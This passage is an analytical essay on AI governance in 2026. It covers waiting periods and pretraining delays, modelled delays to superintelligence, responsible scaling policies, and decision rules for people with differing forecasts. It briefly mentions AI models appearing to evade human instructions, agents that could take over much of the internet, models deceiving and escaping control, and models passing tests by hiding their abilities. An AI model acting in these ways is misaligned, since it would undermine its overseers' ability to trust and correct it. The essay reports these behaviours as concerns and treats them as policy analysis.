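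OpenAI had also stopped training its models for a time, though Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It assumes that only the pretraining run stops. Researchers can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to write code, so the January run benefits from what they learn during the delay. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, six weeks of progress would make that run about 23% more efficient. The company would mainly lose the extra help the new model could have given its researchers if it had arrived earlier.

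The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimated its effect on two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
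|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These results assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, and even 126 days is only about a third of a year. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent evidence.

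Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop completely, makes the same complaint. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison is fair if the time gained is all that matters. But Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks of successful work on either could reduce the danger even if powerful AI arrived almost on schedule. The two-to-three-day estimate does not measure that benefit.

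The delay's commercial cost is also uncertain. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026, *AI*). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but investors evidently did not think the plan would be ruinous.

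### Why AI leaders changed their position

The timing suggests that both incidents and faster progress contributed to these proposals. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, a week before employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman said the intrusion was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to slow down while society prepared for new capabilities. In September, Amodei gave the intrusion as one of his two reasons. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

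His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. OpenAI's figures later supported the view that progress had accelerated. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Pachocki made his proposal when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many in the industry.

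Public pressure and commercial interest are harder to separate from these causes. Campaigners had wanted a slowdown for years, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that pressure grew as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81 billion on the stock market, when it had good reason to look responsible to customers and regulators. Competition can also explain why executives ask for rules that bind everyone while doing less on their own. A company that waits 90 days alone may fall behind its competitors, but it can keep its position if they must wait too.

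People's earlier positions suggest that changed beliefs explain much of the growth in support for a slowdown. Altman and Amodei had dismissed the 2023 pause and came to support some form of slowdown after their view of the danger changed. Yudkowsky already feared superintelligence and had wanted a halt for years. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, before it shortened its timelines in November, but its members already expected superintelligence unusually soon. Narayanan and Kapoor, who still expect slow change, have not joined the calls for a pause.

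Amodei changed his mind about more than timelines. In terms of the threshold rule, he now thinks a delay would remove a larger share of the risk, because researchers can learn from current models how AI systems deceive, cheat and escape control. Someone could share this view of what researchers could do with the time without accepting his forecast, and might then support a short delay even if they expect much slower progress than he does.

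For the most part, though, the leaders who moved towards a slowdown did so because they had become more worried about how soon AI might escape control. If progress slowed and several years passed without another serious incident, many of them would have reason to drop the waiting periods. Their continued support under those conditions would be much better evidence that people can agree on a burdensome measure whatever their forecasts.

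## Agreement in words and agreement in substance

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Eli Lifland all want to slow frontier AI in some way, but they would disagree about almost every clause of a law to do so. They agree mostly in words. An agreement in substance would settle who must do what and when, what the consequences would be, and what each party would give up.

### Five questions for each measure

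Five questions help to tell agreement in substance from agreement in words. Do a measure's supporters agree on the trigger, the event that starts a duty, such as a training run or a release? Do they agree on the threshold, how large or dangerous a model must be before the duty applies? Do they agree on who decides, and on what happens next? Will each of them bear the cost? The table lists the answers for people with different worldviews who have publicly supported some version of each measure.

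| Measure | Trigger | Threshold | Decision-maker | Consequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Weight security | Yes | Against criminals only | Against criminals only | No | Against criminals only |
| Compute governance | No | No | No | No | No |
| Slowdowns | No | No | No | No | Barely tested |

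Supporters of transparency rules agree that companies should have to make disclosures when they build a frontier model, but Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo also wanted companies to announce new capabilities during development, a requirement California left out. Most accept a threshold that exempts small companies. Companies write the disclosures themselves, though Illinois, unlike California, requires outside audits. Nobody has settled what should happen after an alarming disclosure. Ball would leave that decision largely to companies, while Kokotajlo would leave it largely to regulators. The burden of disclosure is easy to accept because large developers already write most of the documents.

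Most supporters of dangerous capability evaluations want them before release, but the July 2026 intrusion, which began inside OpenAI, strengthened the case for testing earlier. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the US government's threshold is classified. Some people want companies to be the final judge, while others prefer officials or private auditors. People also disagree about whether a bad result should lead to extra safeguards, a public warning or an order to stop. Developers accept paying for the tests more readily than delaying a product.

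A company's duty to secure its model weights begins when it holds valuable weights that it has not published. Supporters agree on a standard that keeps out criminals but not on whether to keep out the most capable states. Companies can meet the lower standard on their own authority, while the highest would probably give government agencies a say. Supporters have not agreed on what should happen to a company that falls short. Companies will pay to stop criminals, but Anthropic no longer promises to pay to stop states unless its competitors do too.

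Some supporters of compute governance would act when a company sells chips, and others when a developer starts a large training run. Their thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Some would let the US government decide alone, and others would give China a veto. Depending on the proposal, a company might have to fill in a form, be refused an export licence or have to halt a training run. Nvidia opposes export controls, and American developers who want to stay ahead would oppose a treaty cap.

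Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether to start now or wait for a more capable model, whether to measure text prediction or computing power, and whether developers or a government agency should decide. Their proposed delays range from 60 days to about ten years, while companies have so far volunteered to delay for a few weeks.

These answers come from public statements, and the same people might agree on more if they had to negotiate a bill. Even for transparency rules, how to respond to an alarming discovery is the hardest part to agree on, because the right response depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

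### Shared and different reasons

Ball and Kokotajlo both wanted companies to publish the principles they train their models to follow, because both feared that a small group would control powerful AI in secret. But people who support evaluations often do so for different reasons. Someone worried about AI may expect the tests to reveal a danger, while a sceptic expects them to show there is little to fear.

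A clear test result can end that kind of agreement. Suppose a sceptic and a worried person would both pay for testing if they put the chance that a model is dangerous above 1%, and would both block the model if they put the chance above 50%. The sceptic starts at 2% and the worried person at 50%, so both want a test and neither wants to block the model yet. As in the earlier example, the test correctly flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

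| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2%: test | 50%: test |
| If the test flags the model | 16%: test again | 90%: block |
| If the model passes | 0.2%: stop testing | 10%: test again |

They disagree after either result, even though they follow the same rules and trust the same test. More evidence would bring them back into agreement. If a second, independent test also flagged the model, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 62% and both would block it. If the model passed three such tests, even the worried person's estimate would fall below 1%, and they would stop.

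But a pass damages the agreement more than a warning does. After a warning, the sceptic and the worried person could both accept a short hold while someone repeats the test. After a pass, the sceptic no longer wants to pay for further tests, so the ones that might reassure the worried person may never happen.

In practice, people also disagree about a test's error rates. A sceptic may dismiss a positive result because the test seems unrealistic, and a worried person may suspect that a model passed by hiding its abilities. Repeated tests often share the same flaws, so a second result adds less evidence than it does in the calculation.

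Such an agreement may last longest when test results are unclear, because they contradict neither sceptics nor worried people, and both can go on supporting the tests. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had begun as a set of if-then commitments. It said its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. The tests do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

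An agreement can last even when people support it for different reasons. A company guards its weights against competitors, and a person who fears catastrophe wants it to guard them against terrorists. No discovery about the danger of AI is likely to remove the company's reason. Agreement on evaluations is more vulnerable because evaluations are supposed to answer the question that divides their supporters. Agreements based on shared reasons can also fail, and everyone may then change their mind at once, as the leaders who now favour a slowdown could.

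### What can make agreement look larger than it is

Vague wording is the most obvious reason that agreement in words can differ from agreement in substance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, lists an "Illusion of Consensus" among the traps that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes worse. People debate the term as if they meant the same thing by it. The paper rejects better definitions as a remedy, partly on the grounds that the field should pursue many goals instead of one. That is a reason not to make AGI everyone's research goal, but a definition can still help two people find out whether they agree, as it did in the Asterisk essay.

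Policy terms can also hide disagreement. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's scaling policy, defended its new version in *Responsible scaling policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). In the discussion below the post, a critic said there had been more appetite for "compute thresholding" than for rules that depend on evaluations. Karnofsky replied that he had seen interest in requiring developers to report large training runs but roughly none in limiting the size of those runs. A poll on "compute thresholds" could have counted supporters of reporting and supporters of limits as agreeing.

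A disagreement about a commitment can stay hidden until the commitment becomes hard to keep. In May 2025, to comply with its scaling policy, Anthropic introduced protections against people with modest resources who wanted to make chemical or biological weapons. It considers the burden of these protections reasonable. The policy's next levels were much more demanding, since most people understood them to require protection against states. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic removed the policy's implied promise to pause before it had to choose whether to keep it.

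A survey that recruits from one community can make that community's opinion look like a wider consensus, and the community's members may also share funders. Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' survey of AI governance goals and paid for the adversarial collaboration on forecasts. Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Longview are also among the donors to RAND's centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but a funder still affects which views are prominent when it decides whom to support. The adversarial collaboration showed that shared funding does not always produce agreement.

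Conformity is harder to detect, because people also adopt popular views when the arguments for them are good. One of Karnofsky's critics estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved into plans based on evaluations and company commitments. The critic also said this had become the field's most prestigious work. Another commenter thought the critic was overstating the shift. If the estimate is roughly right, a newcomer who doubted those plans had a career reason to keep quiet. Researchers could look for conformity by asking people the same questions anonymously and under their own names.

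### The accusation of 2023

People may also endorse a measure tactically, because they think they can't get what they really want. The sharpest argument about this concerned responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and the next month Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author identified only as Gabe accused many supporters of such policies of hiding their real views.

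Leahy and Gabe had discussed a halt with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, among others. They wrote that too many of these people thought it would be best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence but considered this infeasible, and stayed quiet about it so that others would take their more modest proposals seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even if nobody said anything false. They complained that it made their work harder, because people kept telling them they were a minority and there was an acceptable way to continue. They singled out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped refine the policies, for his silence.

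Christiano published his view before the end of the month, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He believed very good scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold and would make regulation easier. He wrote that a lasting, enforced global pause, with a halt to making some kinds of computing hardware, would reduce risk significantly further. But he thought governments were unlikely to adopt one without much clearer evidence of danger, and that a pause in the West alone could drive development to countries with laxer rules. He also thought scaling policies made sense to people with a broader range of beliefs.

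Three days later Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. He called scaling policies a robustly good compromise because they should also appeal to people who thought the risks were far-fetched, manageable, or less important than keeping the United States ahead. That list covered only people less worried than he was, and left out people like Leahy, who thought the compromise itself did harm.

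Readers of Leahy and Gabe's post offered a more general defence. One compared the supporters of scaling policies to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless the campaigner denies preferring $20. Another reader asked whether most of the accused wanted a halt at all, and feared that the accusation would present genuine disagreement as secret dishonesty. This second objection is a serious problem for Leahy and Gabe, who relied on private conversations and didn't say how many people had confided in them.

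Christiano and Karnofsky were willing to state their preferences in public, but their example does not show how many others were unwilling. The minimum-wage comparison is also limited. A tactical endorsement is sincere in the sense that the person prefers the policy to nothing, but someone who reads only the endorsement cannot tell whether the person thinks the policy is enough, which was the question that divided Leahy and Gabe from the people they accused.

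Supporters had agreed that certain abilities should trigger a response, but they held different beliefs about what the policies committed a company to do. In 2026, Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and pointed out that the original proposal included an escape clause in case less careful companies rushed ahead. His critic answered that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments the company abandoned.

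### What nominal agreement can build

Defenders of loose agreement can say that it gets institutions started, and scaling policies are good evidence for this. People who never settled what should happen at the most dangerous levels still helped bring about laws requiring such policies. Within a few months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one, according to Williams and Freund, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them by law.

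The policy also changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a written goal gave someone the authority to ask for it. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort, and he is not a neutral source because he works at Anthropic.

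Loose agreement has been less successful at producing evidence that people with different views accept. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments that it was time to act together. This mostly failed because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The policy may even have made the evidence worse, since a crossing could require very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare one. California's transparency law also fell short, because it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute has produced more useful evidence, such as its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had a specific task and access to the models.

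Another argument for a shared statement is that it keeps opponents talking. Conversation has changed some minds, including Ball's when he moved from opposing SB 1047 to supporting SB 53, but he was discussing particular provisions with people who wanted them. The workshop behind the Asterisk essay was also productive because its participants were looking for specific predictions they disagreed on. A declaration that AI should be safe gives opponents much less to discuss, and they can sign it without meeting again.

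### Agreeing on ends

People who agree on the name of a measure but quarrel over its terms might do better to start with their aims. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, RAND, March 2026) proposes two prerequisites for people to benefit from AI. Humans must be able to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful agency, and a global security architecture must keep rival powers stable enough for people to build such a world. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the paper, explains in Irving's *Will We Know if Artificial Intelligence Takes Over?* (2026) that agency allows people to set and pursue all their other goals.

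Yuan (2026) introduces a Chinese version of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University and highlights the claim that China and the United States share an interest in avoiding futures in which they lose their capacity for self-determination.

These aims have some content, because some people reject them. An accelerationist who welcomes humanity's replacement does not want people to keep their agency. A government that hopes to use superintelligence to neutralise its rivals' defences wants to take away those rivals' self-determination. So the proposal rules out the strongest form of the national-competition view.

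It leaves most policy disputes open, though. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also aims to preserve decision-makers' long-term options. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' military uses of AI, without restricting the pace of progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute could defend a complete halt with the same aim, since extinction would end every option. Frelinger and Mueller could therefore join the Institute in endorsing the RAND prerequisites, and each side could still oppose the legislation the other favored.

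### Agreeing on how to measure

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that researchers work towards agreement on scientific questions that policy depends on. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to use evaluation methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what that is. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to take up questions such as which evaluations are valid and what they cost, and to leave aside whether governments should regulate AI now.

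Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. If they fail, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they can attach dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. These rules offer some protection against vague wording and conformity. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS begin with a working group, a special track for papers, and debates, with surveys before and after the conference that could show whether anyone had changed their mind.

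He gives marginal risk as an example of what researchers can agree on. The marginal risk of releasing a model openly is the risk it adds compared with what people could already do without it. The International Scientific Report on AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, found high-level consensus that openness should be evaluated by its marginal risk, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. If the chance of a serious attack is 5% a year with existing tools, and a new open model would raise it to 5.5%, the marginal risk is half a percentage point, and people on both sides can look for evidence about that number.

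They still have to agree on what to compare the model with. If each developer uses the models already available as its baseline, ten releases could each add half a percentage point to the chance of an attack. Together they would raise it from 5% to 10%, although no single release looked dangerous. With a fixed baseline, the tenth release would appear to add ten times as much risk as the first. Companies have an interest in which baseline is used. Williams and Freund warn that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

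NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, though Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this with rules on conflicts of interest. A more serious problem is that a consensus report on AI might say least about the danger that people with the superintelligence view consider most important. Critics say that the IPCC concentrates on expected outcomes, for which scientists can agree on numbers, and plays down more extreme possibilities. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

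Agreement on goals probably lasts the longest, because new evidence about AI rarely changes whether people want to control their own future, but it gives the least guidance on what to do. Agreement on a specific measure gives much more guidance, though events can quickly make the measure obsolete. Anthropic's implied promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, and thresholds based on computing power are already becoming less effective as training needs less of it.

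The IPCC is a hopeful precedent for agreement on measurement. Its assessments have continued for decades, while countries moved from the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets for developed countries to the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. But AI researchers have no measure as widely accepted as temperature is among climate scientists. When OpenAI proposed perplexity as part of a way to limit AI, Anthropic promptly objected that it was easy to game. Researchers will probably find it easier to agree on a method before anyone knows which companies it would hold back.

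## What is lost by choosing only policies that every view accepts

A measure can be acceptable to everyone and still be nobody's first choice. If governments adopt only measures everyone accepts, people on each side give up policies they think would do much more good. How much they give up depends on their forecasts.

### An invented example

Suppose a government can adopt only one of three policies, and AI will develop either gradually or rapidly. The invented scores below represent how much good each policy would do compared with doing nothing.

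| Policy | If AI develops gradually | If AI develops rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | 2 | 2 |
| Open release of powerful models | 8 | −20 |
| Strict licensing of developers | −6 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that AI develops rapidly. To get a policy's expected value, multiply its first score by 1 − p and its second by p, then add the results:

transparency: 2(1 − p) + 2p = 2

open release: 8(1 − p) − 20p = 8 − 28p

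strict licensing: −6(1 − p) + 20p = 26p − 6

Transparency beats open release when p is above 6/28 (about 0.21) and beats licensing when p is below 8/26 (about 0.31). Only people whose forecasts fall in that narrow range would rank it first.

Take a sceptic who puts p at 0.05 and a worried person who puts it at 0.6:

| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | 2 |
| Open release | 6.6 | −8.8 |
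| Strict licensing | −4.7 | 9.6 |
| Lost by settling for transparency | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Coin flip between open release and licensing | 0.95 | 0.4 |

The sceptic and the worried person both approve of transparency, so a survey that measured only support for it would show complete agreement. It would not show that the sceptic thinks open release would do more than three times as much good as transparency, or that the worried person thinks licensing would do nearly five times as much.

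Both sides still have good reason to settle. Each expects the other's favourite policy to do serious harm, so both prefer transparency to a political fight that either is equally likely to win. The sceptic and the worried person would each need about a 59% chance of winning to prefer the fight. The compromise could therefore collapse without any change in their forecasts about AI. If an election convinced one side that it had a 70% chance of getting its way, that side would prefer to fight, and if both sides were overconfident about their chances, both would.

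### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who cannot agree on p or do not trust any estimate of it. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the policy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 2 for transparency, −20 for open release and −6 for licensing, so maximin selects transparency.

Minimax regret compares each policy with what the government could have achieved. The regret of a policy in a given future is the best score available in that future minus the policy's own score. The decision-maker picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

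| Policy | Regret if gradual | Regret if rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Open release | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Strict licensing | 14 | 0 | 14 |

This rule selects licensing. Transparency never does harm, but if AI develops rapidly, a government that chose it has passed up 18 points of protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is closer to maximin. It says that a policy should be helpful, or at least not harmful, if its assumptions prove wrong, and only transparency satisfies it here. An advocate of licensing could use the same scores to argue that licensing is the robust choice, so "robust" has no definite meaning until people say which criterion they are using.

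Another drawback is that neither rule depends on p. Minimax regret would select licensing even if the chance of rapid development were one in a million, and maximin would reject it even if the chance were 99%.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where people disagree about the probabilities or about how the world works. Participants first agree on their goals, the policies they could adopt, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects them. Analysts then run each policy through the model in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and algorithms search the results for the combinations of conditions in which it fails. The participants revise the policy to deal with those conditions, often by adding warning signs to watch for and steps to take if they appear, and then test it again.

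Instead of looking only at the worst case, analysts usually ask over how wide a range of plausible futures a policy does acceptably well compared with the alternatives. They can treat different values of p as the range. Suppose the participants will accept a policy if its expected value is no more than 5 points below that of the best one:

| Shortfall from the best policy | p = 0.05 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
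|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | 4.6 | 0 | 5 |
| Open release | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Strict licensing | 11.3 | 1.5 | 0 |

If every plausible forecast lies between 0.05 and 0.5, transparency is the only policy that passes at every forecast in that range. If the participants also include the worried person's forecast of 0.6, transparency fails there by 2.6 points. If they treat every forecast from 0 to 1 as equally worth considering, licensing passes for the widest range of forecasts, from about 0.17 upwards.

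So people who disagree about p may also disagree about the range. That dispute is easier to settle, because the sceptic has to concede only that 0.5 is a reasonable forecast, not that it is right. The calculation also shows which disagreements about p matter. Nobody needs to argue about whether p is 0.25 or 0.3, since all three policies pass at both.

In an early application, Lempert and a colleague compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. People's opinions of the subsidies depended heavily on their worldview, and standard economic models could not settle the disagreement. The combination was robust both by minimax regret and by the range of futures in which it did well. The choice of criterion matters less when a good combination is available.

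Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that this family of methods can repair fractured conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public. Mengesha wants to apply robust decision making to AI companies' safety policies. He argues that planners who must agree on a forecast before they act either get stuck arguing about assumptions or make confident plans that fail when the forecast is wrong. The main obstacle is that nobody has a tested model of how society would respond to superintelligence, and a thousand runs of a poor model would all share its mistakes. Water planners, by contrast, can simulate a river using long records of its flow.

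### Adopting more than one policy

Governments can usually adopt several policies. If the scores add up, the sceptic would choose transparency and open release, worth 8.6 together, and the worried person would choose transparency and licensing, worth 11.6 together. Both would choose transparency, so neither gives anything up by agreeing to it. They lose out only if they adopt transparency alone.

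Planners for the Colorado River basin used a similar idea. They worked out the best package of measures for each of many futures. Measures that appeared in most of the packages came first, and the planners kept the others in reserve for futures in which they would be needed. This test of common ground is more demanding than asking whether everyone finds a measure acceptable, because the measure must be part of the programme each side would choose for itself. Transparency passes in the invented example, although neither side ranks it first.

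Adopting each side's favourite policy works badly. Open release and licensing together score 2 if AI develops gradually and 0 if it develops rapidly. The pair is worth 1.9 to the sceptic and 0.8 to the worried person, so both would rather have transparency alone. Real policies can interfere with each other even more, since a licensing law that forbids developers to publish weights would prevent open release altogether.

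Nick Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project gives several examples of policies that work against each other. Export controls on chips would help the United States if it had to race China, but they also encourage smuggling, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to verify. Marsh is more enthusiastic about letting China buy chips with verification hardware. That might serve both purposes if China trusted the hardware.

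Political attention is also limited. *Radical Optionality*, the 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, notes that only 27 bills became law in the US Congress in 2023. A modest law may therefore take the place of a stronger one. The worried person values transparency at 2 and licensing at 9.6, so for that person a transparency law does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of licensing by more than 21 percentage points. For the sceptic, it does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of open release by more than 30 points. A modest law can also make further action more likely by building expertise and exposing problems. In California, the weaker SB 53 did not stop the governor from reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, but one state is not much evidence about Congress.

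### The value of waiting

Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose the government holds off on both open release and licensing. If AI turns out to develop gradually, it can still adopt open release and gain 8 points. If AI develops rapidly, the government gains 20 points from licensing, but only if the evidence arrives in time. Call the chance of that w, and assume the government gains nothing if the evidence comes too late. The expected value of waiting is then

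8(1 − p) + 20pw

For the worried person this is 3.2 + 12w, which exceeds the 9.6 points from immediate licensing only if w is above about 0.53. For the sceptic it is 7.6 + w, which exceeds the 6.6 points from immediate open release even if a warning is certain to come too late. The government cannot recall published weights, so for the sceptic the small risk of a very bad outcome outweighs the benefit of immediate release.

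The sceptic's result assumes that waiting does not reduce the benefits of openness. If a delay reduced them by more than about 13%, and no useful warning was likely, the sceptic would publish now. Licensing is easier to undo in principle, but Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to persist, so the sceptic also has reason to fear a temporary licence.

The appeal of waiting therefore also depends on forecasts, above all on whether there will be a clear warning before it is too late. Transparency can accompany any of these choices, and its main benefit may come from raising w, the chance of a timely warning. Each 10-point increase in w is worth 1.2 points to the worried person and 0.1 to the sceptic. They could agree on a disclosure rule and still disagree by a factor of twelve about how much to spend on making it work.

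### Betting on a best estimate

Choosing the policy with the highest expected value does the most good on average, provided the probabilities and scores are right. The worried person who settles for transparency gives up nearly four-fifths of the good they expect from licensing. Anyone who accepts the scores and picks transparency as the best single policy is choosing as if p were between 0.21 and 0.31, even if they decline to name a probability. That is a more precise forecast than most people would defend.

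Donors and researchers have another reason to support work that depends on a particular forecast being right. If some support work that would be useful under rapid development and others support work suited to gradual development, society is prepared for both. If everyone funded only what every view accepts, nobody would develop the more specialised measures that one of those futures might require.

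Narayanan and Kapoor think the probabilities are too poorly grounded for such a calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point to missing records and models, and also ask whether a forecaster's track record could justify trusting their estimate of extinction risk. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, they would need to make around a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. A good record on elections or AI benchmarks therefore can't show whether someone's 1% estimate should be one in a million.

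Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor see catastrophic misalignment as similar, because research might establish that the true risk is zero. They think nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to resolve how history will unfold. If they are right about misalignment, research is worth funding before anyone makes a large bet. But waiting for that research could raise the risk, as measuring YR4 did not, because AI companies keep building stronger models in the meantime.

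The scores can matter more than p. If the −20 and 20 in the example are changed to −200 and 200, the sceptic's expected value for open release falls to −2.4 and that of licensing rises to 4.3. The sceptic now prefers licensing, without thinking rapid development any more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists.

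Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who reject the numbers still rely on an implicit model of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which leaves open by how much. Hickman also points out that in December 2021, while commentators were still saying that Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34%. They raised it to 70% almost two weeks before the invasion in February.

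The Ukraine example is not a strong reply, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting methods work in geopolitics. The point about implicit models is better, because nobody can judge that a policy is "not harmful" without estimating its effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that even the direction of those effects is often uncertain. In their 2024 essay, they wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. In the example, transparency meets both conditions, while open release meets only the first.

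Much of the dispute is about who is acting on the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts of extinction may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, and they object only to governments relying on them. On their view, a donor who puts p at 0.6 can fund a campaign for licensing, but a government that imposes licensing owes citizens a justification they could not reasonably reject. The worried person can answer that inaction needs a justification too, since it exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Better forecasts would not settle whether that principle of legitimate government should still apply when the possible harm is extinction.

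### Scenario planning

Several organisations have tried to plan for more than one future without first agreeing on how likely each one is. *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, builds five contrasting futures from six major uncertainties. It leaves out British government policy so that officials can add a proposal to each scenario and see how well it works. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios intended for the same kind of test, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

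The number of possible futures soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI strategy, describes a study of European competition law in which just five uncertainties would have produced 486 combinations. The study examined the uncertainties mostly one at a time, which was manageable but could hide how they interact. For example, a person might normally prefer slow AI progress but want fast progress if making AI safe turned out to be easy.

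Another study considered 14 uncertainties, which could combine in more than 15 million ways. The researchers reduced these combinations to four scenarios by surveying experts on which outcomes were likely, so the result is no more reliable than the forecasts they were trying to avoid. Convergence Analysis accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners must decide which scenarios are more likely. It therefore presents scenario planning as a way to find the right questions to forecast.

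### Scenario scrutiny

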